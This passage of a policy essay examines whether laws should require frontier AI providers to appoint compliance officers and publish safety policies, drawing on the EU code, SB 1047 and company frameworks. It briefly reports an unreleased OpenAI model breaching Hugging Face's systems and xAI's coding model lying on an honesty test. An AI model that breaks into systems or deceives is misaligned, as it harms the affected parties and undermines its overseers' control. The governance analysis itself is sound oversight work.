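# Requiring general-purpose AI providers to appoint a compliance officer and adopt written safety policies

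## What a compliance officer and a written safety policy are

A general-purpose AI provider is a company that develops a model able to do many kinds of tasks and puts it on the market under its own name. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are providers, but a bank that builds a customer helpline on one of their models ordinarily is not. Lawmakers who want providers to manage the dangers of their models have borrowed two requirements from older industries such as banking and aviation. The provider must appoint a compliance officer, a named senior person who monitors whether the company follows the law and its own rules. It must also adopt, follow and keep current a written safety policy that sets out how it assesses and reduces its models' risks.

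EU law uses "provider" where American state laws use "developer", and the term "frontier" AI is common in both places. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so they are a minority of general-purpose models. The heavier legal duties mostly apply to frontier models. In the EU, these duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models.

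Much of the detail on who does what inside a company comes from the EU's code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool that providers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the text of the code's safety chapter and a statement from the experts who chaired the drafting. The chairs had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk duties.

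### One bad test result

Suppose a provider plans to release a new model on Thursday. Under its safety policy, it can't release a model until the model's filters block at least 99% of test requests for help making a biological weapon. On Tuesday, the final test shows that they block only 96%. Customers are waiting, and a proper fix would take two weeks. One engineer suspects that a few of the test requests were harmless and the filters were right to let them through, which would make the true figure higher. Somebody has to decide whether to release the model on Thursday, and other people have to be able to object.

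The decision belongs first to the accountable executive, the senior person who runs the risky business and answers for its safety, in this case the head of product. The head of product has the most to gain from ignoring the risk, but also controls the engineers, the budget and the launch date, so nobody else can get the filters fixed. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "risk owner" for a person responsible for managing a particular risk. Under the EU code, companies should likewise give ownership of systemic risk to executives who already run research or product development. The head of product can postpone the launch, order the fix, or have the team clean up the test and run it again, but the policy does not allow releasing the model at 96.

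The compliance officer's job on Tuesday is narrow. The officer confirms that the team ran the test the policy prescribes, sees that 96 is below the required 99, and tells the head of product that a launch would breach the policy. If the head of product goes ahead anyway, the officer takes it to the board. The officer does not fix the filters, run the launch, or reopen the question of whether 99 was the right number two days before a release. Titles for the post vary. The code's examples are a chief risk officer and a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework", and under the code the officer carries out risk assessments as well as monitoring. A provider that wants the code's presumption of compliance must keep this person out of research and product development, though the code is less strict with small companies.

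A separate question is whether the officer should also be able to block the launch. A veto makes the officer harder to ignore, but it also means the officer is making business decisions, which someone else will then have to monitor.

Internal audit comes in later, perhaps in the autumn, and examines the work of both. It checks whether the 100 test requests were any good, whether the product team reran the test until it passed, and whether the officer heard about the 96 through a regular report or by chance. Engineers often use "internal audit" for any check that a company carries out on itself. Schuett separates that loose sense from the strict one in corporate governance, where internal audit is a standing team that evaluates the company's risk management, is independent of senior management, and reports directly to the board. He explains that the chief risk officer tells the directors how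 large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far they can trust that figure.

The directors need both because they see little of the company's work themselves. The board oversees the other three roles and has power over management, including the power to replace the chief executive. But non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what the executives choose to tell them. If the head of product describes Tuesday's test to the board as "broadly in line with our target", a director cannot know that the figure was 96 unless someone outside the product team is free to mention it. EU texts use the broader term "management body", which covers both directing the business (the executive function) and overseeing those who direct it (the supervisory function). "Board" here means the supervisory side.

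### The three lines model

This division of labour comes from the three lines model, a scheme for assigning responsibility for risk inside a company. The code's safety chapter follows the model closely without naming it.

The standard text is from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. People in first-line roles deliver the company's products and manage the associated risks. In the example, these are the head of product and the engineers below. People in second-line roles, including the compliance officer, provide expertise and support on risk, and monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit. The board is above all three. The IIA acknowledges in a footnote that the board is logically a line too, but leaves it unnumbered to avoid confusion.

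The origin of the three lines model is uncertain. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, reports theories that trace it to the military, sport and factory quality control, and writes that it was probably first mentioned explicitly in 2003, in either a report by the British financial regulator or an academic paper. It spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when bank supervisors began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. It was called "three lines of defense" until the IIA (2020) dropped the last two words, reasoning that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves.

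In the IIA text, the lines are roles and not departments, so a single team or even a single person can hold first-line and second-line duties at once. Schuett gives the example of a legal department, where lawyers who only advise are in the second line, while those responsible for making sure the company complies are in the first. It is therefore hard to tell from a job title which line someone is in. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an example. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published policies of twelve AI companies and found that only Anthropic's described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail; eight of the twelve got zero on that criterion. Yet they could not tell which line Anthropic's officer was in. Under the policy they assessed, the officer approved training and deployment decisions,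 which looks like running the business, and also oversaw whether the company carried out the policy, which looks like monitoring it.

Second-line staff such as compliance officers support management and contribute to its decisions, so the IIA describes them as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. A company can give its compliance officer direct access to the board, which the IIA regards as fully consistent with the model, but the officer still works alongside the people whose conduct is in question. Only internal audit is defined by its independence from management, which it keeps by staying out of management's decisions.

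Schuett collects several criticisms of the model. Critics say that the second line is often too close to the people pursuing profit and lacks the skill to challenge them, that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it, and that having several people in charge may mean nobody really is. He thinks these are real weaknesses but not reasons to reject the model. He also found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, which seems surprising given how many large companies have adopted it. The model is useful for asking who does what, but its popularity is weak evidence that it makes anyone safer.

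### The safety policy and the documents around it

Companies use different names for their safety policies. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy, while the EU code and California's law both use "framework". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with a published policy of this kind, the earliest from September 2023. A typical policy lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, and sets out when the company will test for them and what protections it will add if it finds them. All twelve policies include some measures to prevent misuse of a released model and some arrangement for accountability. Eight set conditions under which the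 company would stop developing a model.

A safety policy is a statement of what the company will do. The rule about 99 requests in 100 is a line from such a policy, and it applies to this model and the next.

A model report records what the company found when it examined a particular model, such as the 96. Under the EU code, a provider must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report before it places a model on the market. The report must include the test results, a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, and an account of how the company decided to proceed. Many companies also publish shorter documents about their models under names such as "model card" and "system card". An inspector needs to distinguish the report from the policy because a company can break its policy and still report accurately. This would happen if the company released the model on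 Thursday and reported the figure as 96. If it reported 99 instead, it would appear to have kept its policy, but the report would be false.

An ethics statement sets out what a company values, and many AI companies have one. A statement such as "we build AI that benefits everyone" may be sincere, but it is too vague for anyone to judge whether a filter that blocks 96 requests in 100 complies with it. Schuett suggests that internal audit could check how far a company has put its principles into practice. The auditor would first have to make those principles specific enough to check, and the result would look a lot like a policy.

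A technical standard is written outside the company and sets out what other people regard as adequate. A financial auditor, for example, compares a firm's accounts with a recognised accounting standard. For AI, Campos and colleagues suggest that frontier developers could draw on ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, two international standards on how organisations manage AI and its risks. Neither specifies whether 99 in 100 is strict enough or how to put together the 100 requests, so for now the provider largely writes the rule that its own officer applies.

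In practice, a company may spread its safety rules, findings and goals across several documents. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 separates the policy from the company's Risk Reports, which give its findings about its models, and from a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that Anthropic expressly does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and says separate compliance documents address legal requirements, including California's. A company's best-known safety document may therefore not be the one the law governs. A company should be able to tell an inspector which text it regards as its legal safety policy and which promises it has made elsewhere.

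### Why the two duties come as a pair

Without a written policy, the officer in the example can still tell the head of product on Tuesday that 96 sounds low. The head of product, who has a launch on Thursday, replies that 96 is excellent, that rival models do worse, and that the test was flawed anyway. This may even be right, but the officer has no rule to point to, so the argument comes down to one senior employee's judgment against another's.

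Now suppose the company has the policy but no officer. The rule still requires 99. The head of product reads the result on Tuesday evening, decides that the engineer was right about the harmless requests, and approves the release. Nobody hides anything, but it is no one's job to compare the result with the rule. If an auditor does so in the autumn, the model will already have been on the market for months.

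Lawmakers and companies have both paired written policies with assigned responsibility. A single US rule requires investment advisers to have written compliance policies and a chief compliance officer. The EU code requires a provider's framework to describe who holds which responsibility for systemic risk. Anthropic combined a 
written policy with a designated officer before any law required it to. The first version of its policy included a promise to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from GovAI.

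Anthropic's first policy gives a small example of why it helps to have a rule that can be checked. It required the company to test its models every three months. In October 2024, in its update log for the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its most recent round of tests three days late, and that some of the tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The delay was trivial, and the company judged that none of the lapses had posed more than minimal risk. But if the policy had only promised to test "regularly", there would have been no deadline to miss and no delay to disclose. Anthropic concluded that it needed both better tracking of its own compliance and more flexibility, and it lengthened the interval to six months because rushed tests are worse tests. The company was thus able to loosen a rule it had broken, and an officer who only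 compares conduct with the current text has nothing to report once the text has changed.

Vague wording has much the same effect. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most important steps, including pausing development. If the policy in the example had promised to block weapons requests "as appropriate", a result of 96 would not have breached it, and the compliance officer could have approved the launch in good conscience.

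## The case for the mandate and the objections to it

Supporters of the two duties mainly argue that they would make companies accountable. In a large company, they say, so many people share responsibility for releasing a model that nobody answers for it, and outsiders cannot find out which risks the company knew about. An investigator could prove that the company received warnings if they had to go to a designated officer, and written policies would let outsiders show when the company breaks its promises. Supporters also argue that the law must impose these duties because companies will not reliably adopt them voluntarily.

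Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, makes most of this argument in its plan for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The plan would require every large developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety policy, to "help provide direct accountability".

### Who answers for a release

In the example of the weapons filters, one head of product could make the decision alone, but real companies divide such decisions among several groups. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. If a model then causes serious harm, the advisers can say that they only advised, the executives that they weighed expert advice, and the directors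 that nobody told them of a problem, and all of them may be right.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. It recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer and establish who has the authority to decide.

A company has good reason to consult many people, since few understand both virology and network security, but it can still have one of them sign.

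This part of the argument supports naming an accountable executive more than naming a compliance officer. If the problem is that nobody is accountable for the release, the remedy is to name the person who decides on it, and a compliance officer is deliberately not that person. ARI's proposed officer would both maintain the policy and ensure the company implements it, a role somewhere between the two. The case for a separate compliance officer depends more on the problem of what the company knew.

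### What the company knew

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August. Although they have the power to sue, their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) relied on press reports as evidence of earlier signs of trouble. One report described earlier tests that had turned up disconnected monitoring systems. Another cited four anonymous people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from its many simultaneous tests.

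Two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. That confirms a gap, but not who had noticed it or when. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the breach fell outside California's disclosure rules, so OpenAI did not have to reveal it.

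Before the breach, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, had already found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

A named recipient helps because warnings sent to that person leave a record. Suppose the engineer who saw the 96 writes to the compliance officer on Tuesday and the model goes out on Thursday. An investigator can then prove that the company knew by Tuesday, without having to work out which of several hundred people had heard about it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy already lets staff report suspected breaches, anonymously if they wish, to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. Anthropic promises to document each report and its findings, and to update the board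 every quarter. A director can receive complaints about the officer.

The mandate may also discourage people from putting concerns in writing. A manager who knows that a message to the officer will count as proof of knowledge has a reason to discuss the matter in person instead. The officer therefore needs a right to see test results without waiting for someone to send them. Otherwise, problems will be missing from the company's records and the officer will not know about them.

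### Proving a breach

A rule that can be checked is useful to outsiders as well as to the company's own officer. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a policy under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, Gallagher reports that xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding models do. Whoever is right, the policy set a numerical threshold, so outsiders could see that the model had exceeded it, and xAI had to give a reason they could judge.

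The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was harder to settle. It was the first model that OpenAI classed as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not implemented the safeguards its framework requires at that level against misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developer did not intend. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that those safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability is combined with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" but said it was complying with California's law, which by then required large developers to follow their published policies.

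The disputed words are in a table in OpenAI's framework. One column describes the risks of a model with High cyber capability, including that "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy it could get around the company's controls. The next column lists the required safeguards, including protections against misalignment, without making them conditional on long-range autonomy. The Midas Project's reading is therefore more natural, although the column requires these protections for large-scale use inside OpenAI, not for public release. Another problem with OpenAI's reading is that it would make these protections depend on long-range autonomy, which the company says it has no robust way to evaluate, according to Gallagher.

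No independent body could settle the question before the release, and afterwards the California attorney general's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating. Still, the critics could base their argument on the framework, and OpenAI had to state its interpretation publicly.

### What companies did with their own promises

A legal duty would add little if companies kept their voluntary commitments. But ARI claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that over two years each of the three leading developers "walked back or worked around" its own safety commitments. The three are evidently Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

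Anthropic's changes are the easiest to follow because the company publishes a list of them. In October 2024, it allowed more time between tests and downgraded a threshold for models that could replicate and adapt on their own. Reaching the threshold had automatically triggered stricter protections, but would now trigger only further testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that abilities at that level did not need the stricter protections. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level of danger before its models reached that level, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not develop in clearly separate levels. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its "ASL-3" security standard had to stop, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main route to the harms in question. Each explanation is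 plausible, but it does not look good that Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard in the same month it first activated the ASL-3 protections and had to meet that standard.

The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic had previously promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it lacked them. Version 3.0 presents the more demanding protections as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that it leads its competitors, or strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have strong protections.

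Anthropic justified the change by saying that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the protections were probably more than any single company could achieve. It also argued that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. GovAI researchers who examined the new policy pointed out that the old promise had always had an escape clause and that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, but on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept.

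Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave another reason for it that matters to anyone drafting a law. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky felt enormous pressure under the old policy to find that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding otherwise could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But if a company tests its own models and suffers when it finds a danger, a stricter promise gives it a stronger reason to misread the results.

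OpenAI loosened its safety policy in April 2025. It had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing "high risk" models after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI could adjust its requirements after a rival's release only if the overall level of risk did not increase. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them. The new version does contain more detail about safeguards, but it also gives OpenAI more room to release dangerous models.

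The framework faced its hardest test in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have "Critical" cyber capability. It had committed to halt further development of any such model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had already stopped some work after the Hugging Face breach. Over this period, it paused one type of training for two weeks on models intended for release, put its largest planned training run on hold, and kept many Astra workloads paused, while others continued under tighter security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that the model was Critical. Two days later, the company released Astra with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

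Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when it had a written Critical standard, which an inspector could check by asking for the dated document. The episode is evidence against the most cynical view of voluntary policies, since by its own account OpenAI accepted great cost and delay. But the breach and the Astra finding came so close together that nobody can say how much of the pause was due to the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting the framework now that its models have reached the top of the scale.

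The evidence against Google is the weakest. On February 12, 2026, it released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its policy, Google promises new evaluations whenever an update materially improves performance. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older model and was covered by its evaluations, and later that Google had run further tests and concluded that it could release the model safely. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the update, with a separate report from which Gallagher infers, perhaps rightly, that Deep Think had been running on the new model. But Google promised only to evaluate, so if it did the additional tests it may have kept its word, whether or not it published them. ARI's claim has better support in the Future of Life Institute's finding that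 Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all weakened their pledges to pause.

So ARI is right about Anthropic and OpenAI and probably about Google, though "walked back or worked around" covers everything from an openly explained revision to an alleged evasion. Voluntary promises may still have some value. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against weapons requests. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), which reports on its non-binding goals, lists one security project postponed from May to September and an automated system for attacking its own filters finished almost three months early. Companies seem to keep their voluntary promises but reconsider any that would make them fall behind competitors.

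Anthropic's own explanation is then the best argument for a mandate, because a law can bind its competitors too. But if each company only has to follow a policy it wrote itself, a careful company still competes with rivals whose policies are less strict. A duty to have a policy does not solve Anthropic's problem unless the law also regulates what the policy contains.

### Paper compliance

A company can adopt a written policy and appoint a compliance officer without changing its conduct. Gallagher makes this complaint about the existing laws, arguing that they created accountability on paper with no mechanism to check it. In its report, the Future of Life Institute likewise describes the published policies as having "weak teeth" and warns that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI are an unreliable guide to what their companies do. The new duty could make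 matters worse if regulators and journalists see that the paperwork is in order and stop asking questions.

ARI answers the objection by proposing that a government team test the models and inspect each company continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. The team would assess whether the company follows its policy and, separately, whether the policy is good enough. A compliance officer and a written policy would make this much easier, because the examiners would have someone to question and something to compare the company's conduct with. But this answer only defends a mandate with inspections, and the duty to appoint an officer and publish a policy remains open to the objection on its own.

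Even with inspections, the accountability argument gives good reason to think only that an investigator could find out who was responsible, what they knew and which rule they broke. Accountability would make the models safer only if people who expected to be found out took precautions beforehand, and those precautions worked. Neither follows from the argument, so claims of a safety benefit need evidence about what companies and their models do.

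### The officer as scapegoat

Suppose the officer in the example warns the head of product, appeals to the board, and is overruled. The company releases the model and someone uses it to cause harm. The name the regulator has on file is the officer's, even though the officer had no power to stop the launch. Executives who understand this can protect themselves by appointing someone respectable but powerless to take the blame, and able candidates who see the risk will refuse the job.

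This objection is serious, though it comes from the design of the post and not from any particular critic in the AI debate. The reply is that the same record that proves what the company knew can protect the officer, because a dated warning to the head of product shows who overruled whom. But the record protects the officer only if the law also names the accountable executive and judges the officer by whether they checked, warned and escalated, not by how the launch turned out.

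### Weak policies under binding law

If a company can be punished for breaking its safety policy, its lawyers have a strong incentive to remove the commitments from it. ARI argued in 2025 that nothing in California's law would stop a large company from writing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it doesn't consider them important. A company that regrets a real commitment can also publish a new version of its policy without it.

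Gallagher already sees this happening in the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that Anthropic wrote for California's law and published shortly before the law took effect. By Gallagher's account, the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding protections to them, while the detailed commitments stay in the voluntary policy. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the legal document, because it is so easy to follow. In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document for its legal duties, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires.

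A company can have legitimate reasons for keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the one the law requires. Anthropic says it wants its main policy to stay focused on the gravest risks and not expand to address every legal obligation. A company might also want to set itself an ambitious target without risking a fine for missing it, and the public would lose something if companies stopped setting such targets. These are reasons to tolerate the voluntary document, but they don't justify making the legally required one thin.

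The usual reply is to put minimum content into the law. ARI would have each policy explain how the company evaluates each risk and why its methods are sufficient. The policy would also set thresholds based on test results or the model's behavior, and specify a point at which the company notifies the authorities. The government would set the standard for what is adequate. This seems to be the right answer, but it gives up much of the mandate's appeal to lawmakers, which was that they did not have to decide how safe is safe enough.

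### The cost to smaller companies

An officer, a few staff and a set of documented procedures cost about the same whether a company has one important model or ten. If they cost $3 million a year, that is 0.6% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 30% for one that takes in $10 million. Large companies can afford the mandate and may quietly welcome it.

Dean Ball, later a White House technology adviser, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that a law triggered by the computing power used to train a model will cover more and more companies as computing gets cheaper, and could stifle innovation well beyond the frontier. They would instead apply the rules to companies that spend above a certain amount on AI research or computing, which at present might mean five to ten American firms. ARI's plan combines the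 two approaches by covering only companies that train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training.

The objection is much weaker with thresholds like these, since a company that spends $100 million on training can afford a compliance officer. It still applies in part to a growing company that has just crossed the threshold and suddenly has the same duties as Google.

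### Liability and outside standards

Some lawmakers would rather make developers liable for the harm they cause. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, included a duty to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and would have let the attorney general sue for damages. The argument for liability is that a company facing large enough damages has a reason to find the right precautions itself, including ones no regulator would have thought to require, and cannot avoid liability by writing a weaker policy.

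But liability works only if someone can prove fault, which is hard without knowing what the company knew. It also applies only after the harm is done, and the worst accidents people fear from AI would cost more than any company could pay. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have imposed liability and also required developers to submit written safety plans.

The case for outside standards is harder to answer. Gallagher compares AI with accounting, where a private board of experts writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision, and nobody thinks a company should write the rules for its own audit. ARI agrees that developers should contribute their expertise but not decide what is adequate. Anthropic partly supports this view, saying in its 2026 policy that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether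 the case is good enough.

None of these critics argues against an officer or a written policy. ARI wants both, along with the standards and the examiners. The objection is about what lawmakers should put their effort into first. If they pass only one AI law this decade, they may regret using it just to require an officer and a written policy. But the standards do not yet exist, and a regulator who has to write them would learn a good deal from reading what the companies have tried.

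### A fast-moving technology

Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example of how quickly a rule about AI can become outdated. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Soon after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its improvement to spending longer on each question rather than to a vastly larger training run. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. A detailed safety rule could become outdated in the same way, and the company would still have to follow it.

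They respond by proposing to regulate the company and its procedures, which change more slowly than its models. They do not endorse any particular set of duties, but a named officer and a policy the company writes itself suit this approach well, since neither depends on how a model works. According to Gallagher, Ball has also said that not prescribing the content of safety policies is arguably a strength of California's law.

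Self-written policies also go out of date. OpenAI began rewriting its framework sixteen months after the last major revision, and Anthropic stopped listing specific controls for future models because it found the lists too rigid. A law must therefore let companies revise their policies, but this also lets them weaken the parts that have become inconvenient. ARI proposes a minimum standard that the regulator reviews periodically. Technical requirements could change as the science improves, but the margin of safety could not fall below the one set in the previous review.

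Someone would still have to judge which changes reduce the margin of safety. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped routinely checking whether its training data matched its published principles for its models, because the check had found nothing that its other reviews had missed. Stopping may have been a sensible use of staff time, or it may have removed a safeguard that had not yet been needed, and for now Anthropic makes that judgment itself.

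## What AI laws now require of providers

Several AI statutes in the EU and the United States require general-purpose AI providers to write a safety policy, and the American ones also require them to publish it. No AI statute in either place explicitly requires them to appoint a compliance officer. That role appears in a voluntary European code, in a California bill that the governor vetoed, in the first version of a New York law and, indirectly, in the instructions Illinois gives to outside auditors.

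Several of these laws require a provider to name a contact who answers the regulator's letters or, if the company is foreign, a local representative. Neither needs to have any say over safety, so appointing one is not the same as appointing a compliance officer.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's first set of duties applies to every general-purpose model on the EU market. Under Article 53(1)(c), the provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including how it detects and respects notices from authors and publishers who refuse to let others mine their work for data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of Article 53's documentation requirements, but they still need this policy. Providers do not have to publish the policy, but they must publish a summary of the material they used to train the model.

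The only policy the EU AI Act requires of every provider is a copyright policy, which does not address safety. The Act does not specify who should be in charge of it. Signatories to the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to put the policy in a single document and assign responsibility for carrying it out.

Further duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article does not mention a safety policy or a compliance officer, although a company could hardly meet these duties without writing something down. Article 54 requires most providers based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who keeps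 the technical documents and deals with the AI Office. The representative could be an outside law firm that does not assess the model's safety.

### The code's safety framework

The written safety policy comes from the code, whose safety chapter commits signatories to adopting a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework (Commitment 1, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). The code's glossary defines "state-of-the-art" as going beyond best practice, so copying competitors may not be enough.

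The framework must explain how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. It must use measurable tiers, based on what a model can do, for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. At least one tier must lie beyond the current model's abilities, so that the company already has a rule for a more dangerous successor. The company describes the protections each tier would require and estimates when its models will reach the next one. The framework must also describe how the company approves changes to it.

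A signatory must approve its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and give the AI Office the full text within five business days of approval. It must then review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if something has seriously undermined it. The review must cover any failure by the company to follow the framework, and the reasons for it.

The public gets much less, because a signatory has to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company that thinks publication would not help can argue that it does not have to publish anything. The American state laws instead require a company to publish its framework, with redactions, but do not automatically give the regulator a fuller copy.

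### Measure 8.1 and its four responsibilities

The code's nearest equivalent to an officer requirement is Measure 8.1, which requires signatories to "clearly define responsibilities" for systemic risk at every level of the company. It lists four responsibilities, which each company can allocate among its board, executives, operational teams and any internal or external auditors to suit its structure.

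That leaves a lot open, so the measure also describes an arrangement that creates a presumption of compliance. A company that adopts this arrangement, as appropriate for the risks of its models, does not have to argue that another structure is just as good.

| Responsibility | Who holds it under the presumption | Easier version for small and mid-sized companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight: supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body | One board member may be mainly responsible |
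| Ownership: managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research or product, with managers below them | No separate version |
| Support and monitoring: helping the owners, checking their work and assessing risks | At least one executive who does not run the risky work | At least one executive with this task |
| Assurance: telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside help as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the arrangements itself |

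The executive responsible for support and monitoring is the compliance officer. The rule that keeps this person out of the risky work is the most useful part of the measure, because without it a company could have its head of product monitor their own work. The version for smaller companies does not repeat the rule and seems to allow this.

Even a signatory does not strictly have to appoint such an executive. It could give the monitoring to a committee and defend that choice, but it would lose the presumption. Although the framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility, the code does not require the company to publish anyone's name.

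### Companies that do not sign

No company has to sign the code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Under Article 55, a provider of a model with systemic risk that does not sign the code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a provider compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. The Commission also warns that the provider may receive more requests for information.

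A non-signatory therefore doesn't break the law merely by having no compliance officer. But it must explain how it manages systemic risk without one, and for many companies, writing that explanation would be harder than appointing an officer. An inspector can also reasonably ask who checks the head of product's work.

### The officer clause in SB 1047

In the United States, the officer clause began with the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed bill better known as SB 1047. It would have applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, whatever the company's revenue. It would also have applied to a company that trained such a model further, using at least 3×10^25 additional operations at a cost above $10 million.

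Before training began, the developer had to write a "safety and security protocol". It had to publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general, who could demand the full text. It also had to ensure that its staff and contractors followed the protocol, partly by "designating senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". These people would monitor and report on how the company carried out the protocol.

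That is most of a compliance officer's job. But the bill set no conditions on who the senior personnel could be, whom they would report to, or what other work they could do, so the head of product would have qualified.

An earlier draft would have put more pressure on top executives. According to LegiPlex, it required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a yearly certification of compliance under penalty of perjury. Such a signature makes an executive answerable for the statement's truth, but it does not give anyone the job of checking it. The bill that passed still required a statement of compliance to the attorney general, though its official summary no longer mentions perjury.

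SB 1047 also required the protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them. The later state laws have no equivalent. Losing this requirement may matter more than losing the officer clause, since an officer with a vague policy has little to enforce.

### New York's clause and Anthropic's proposal

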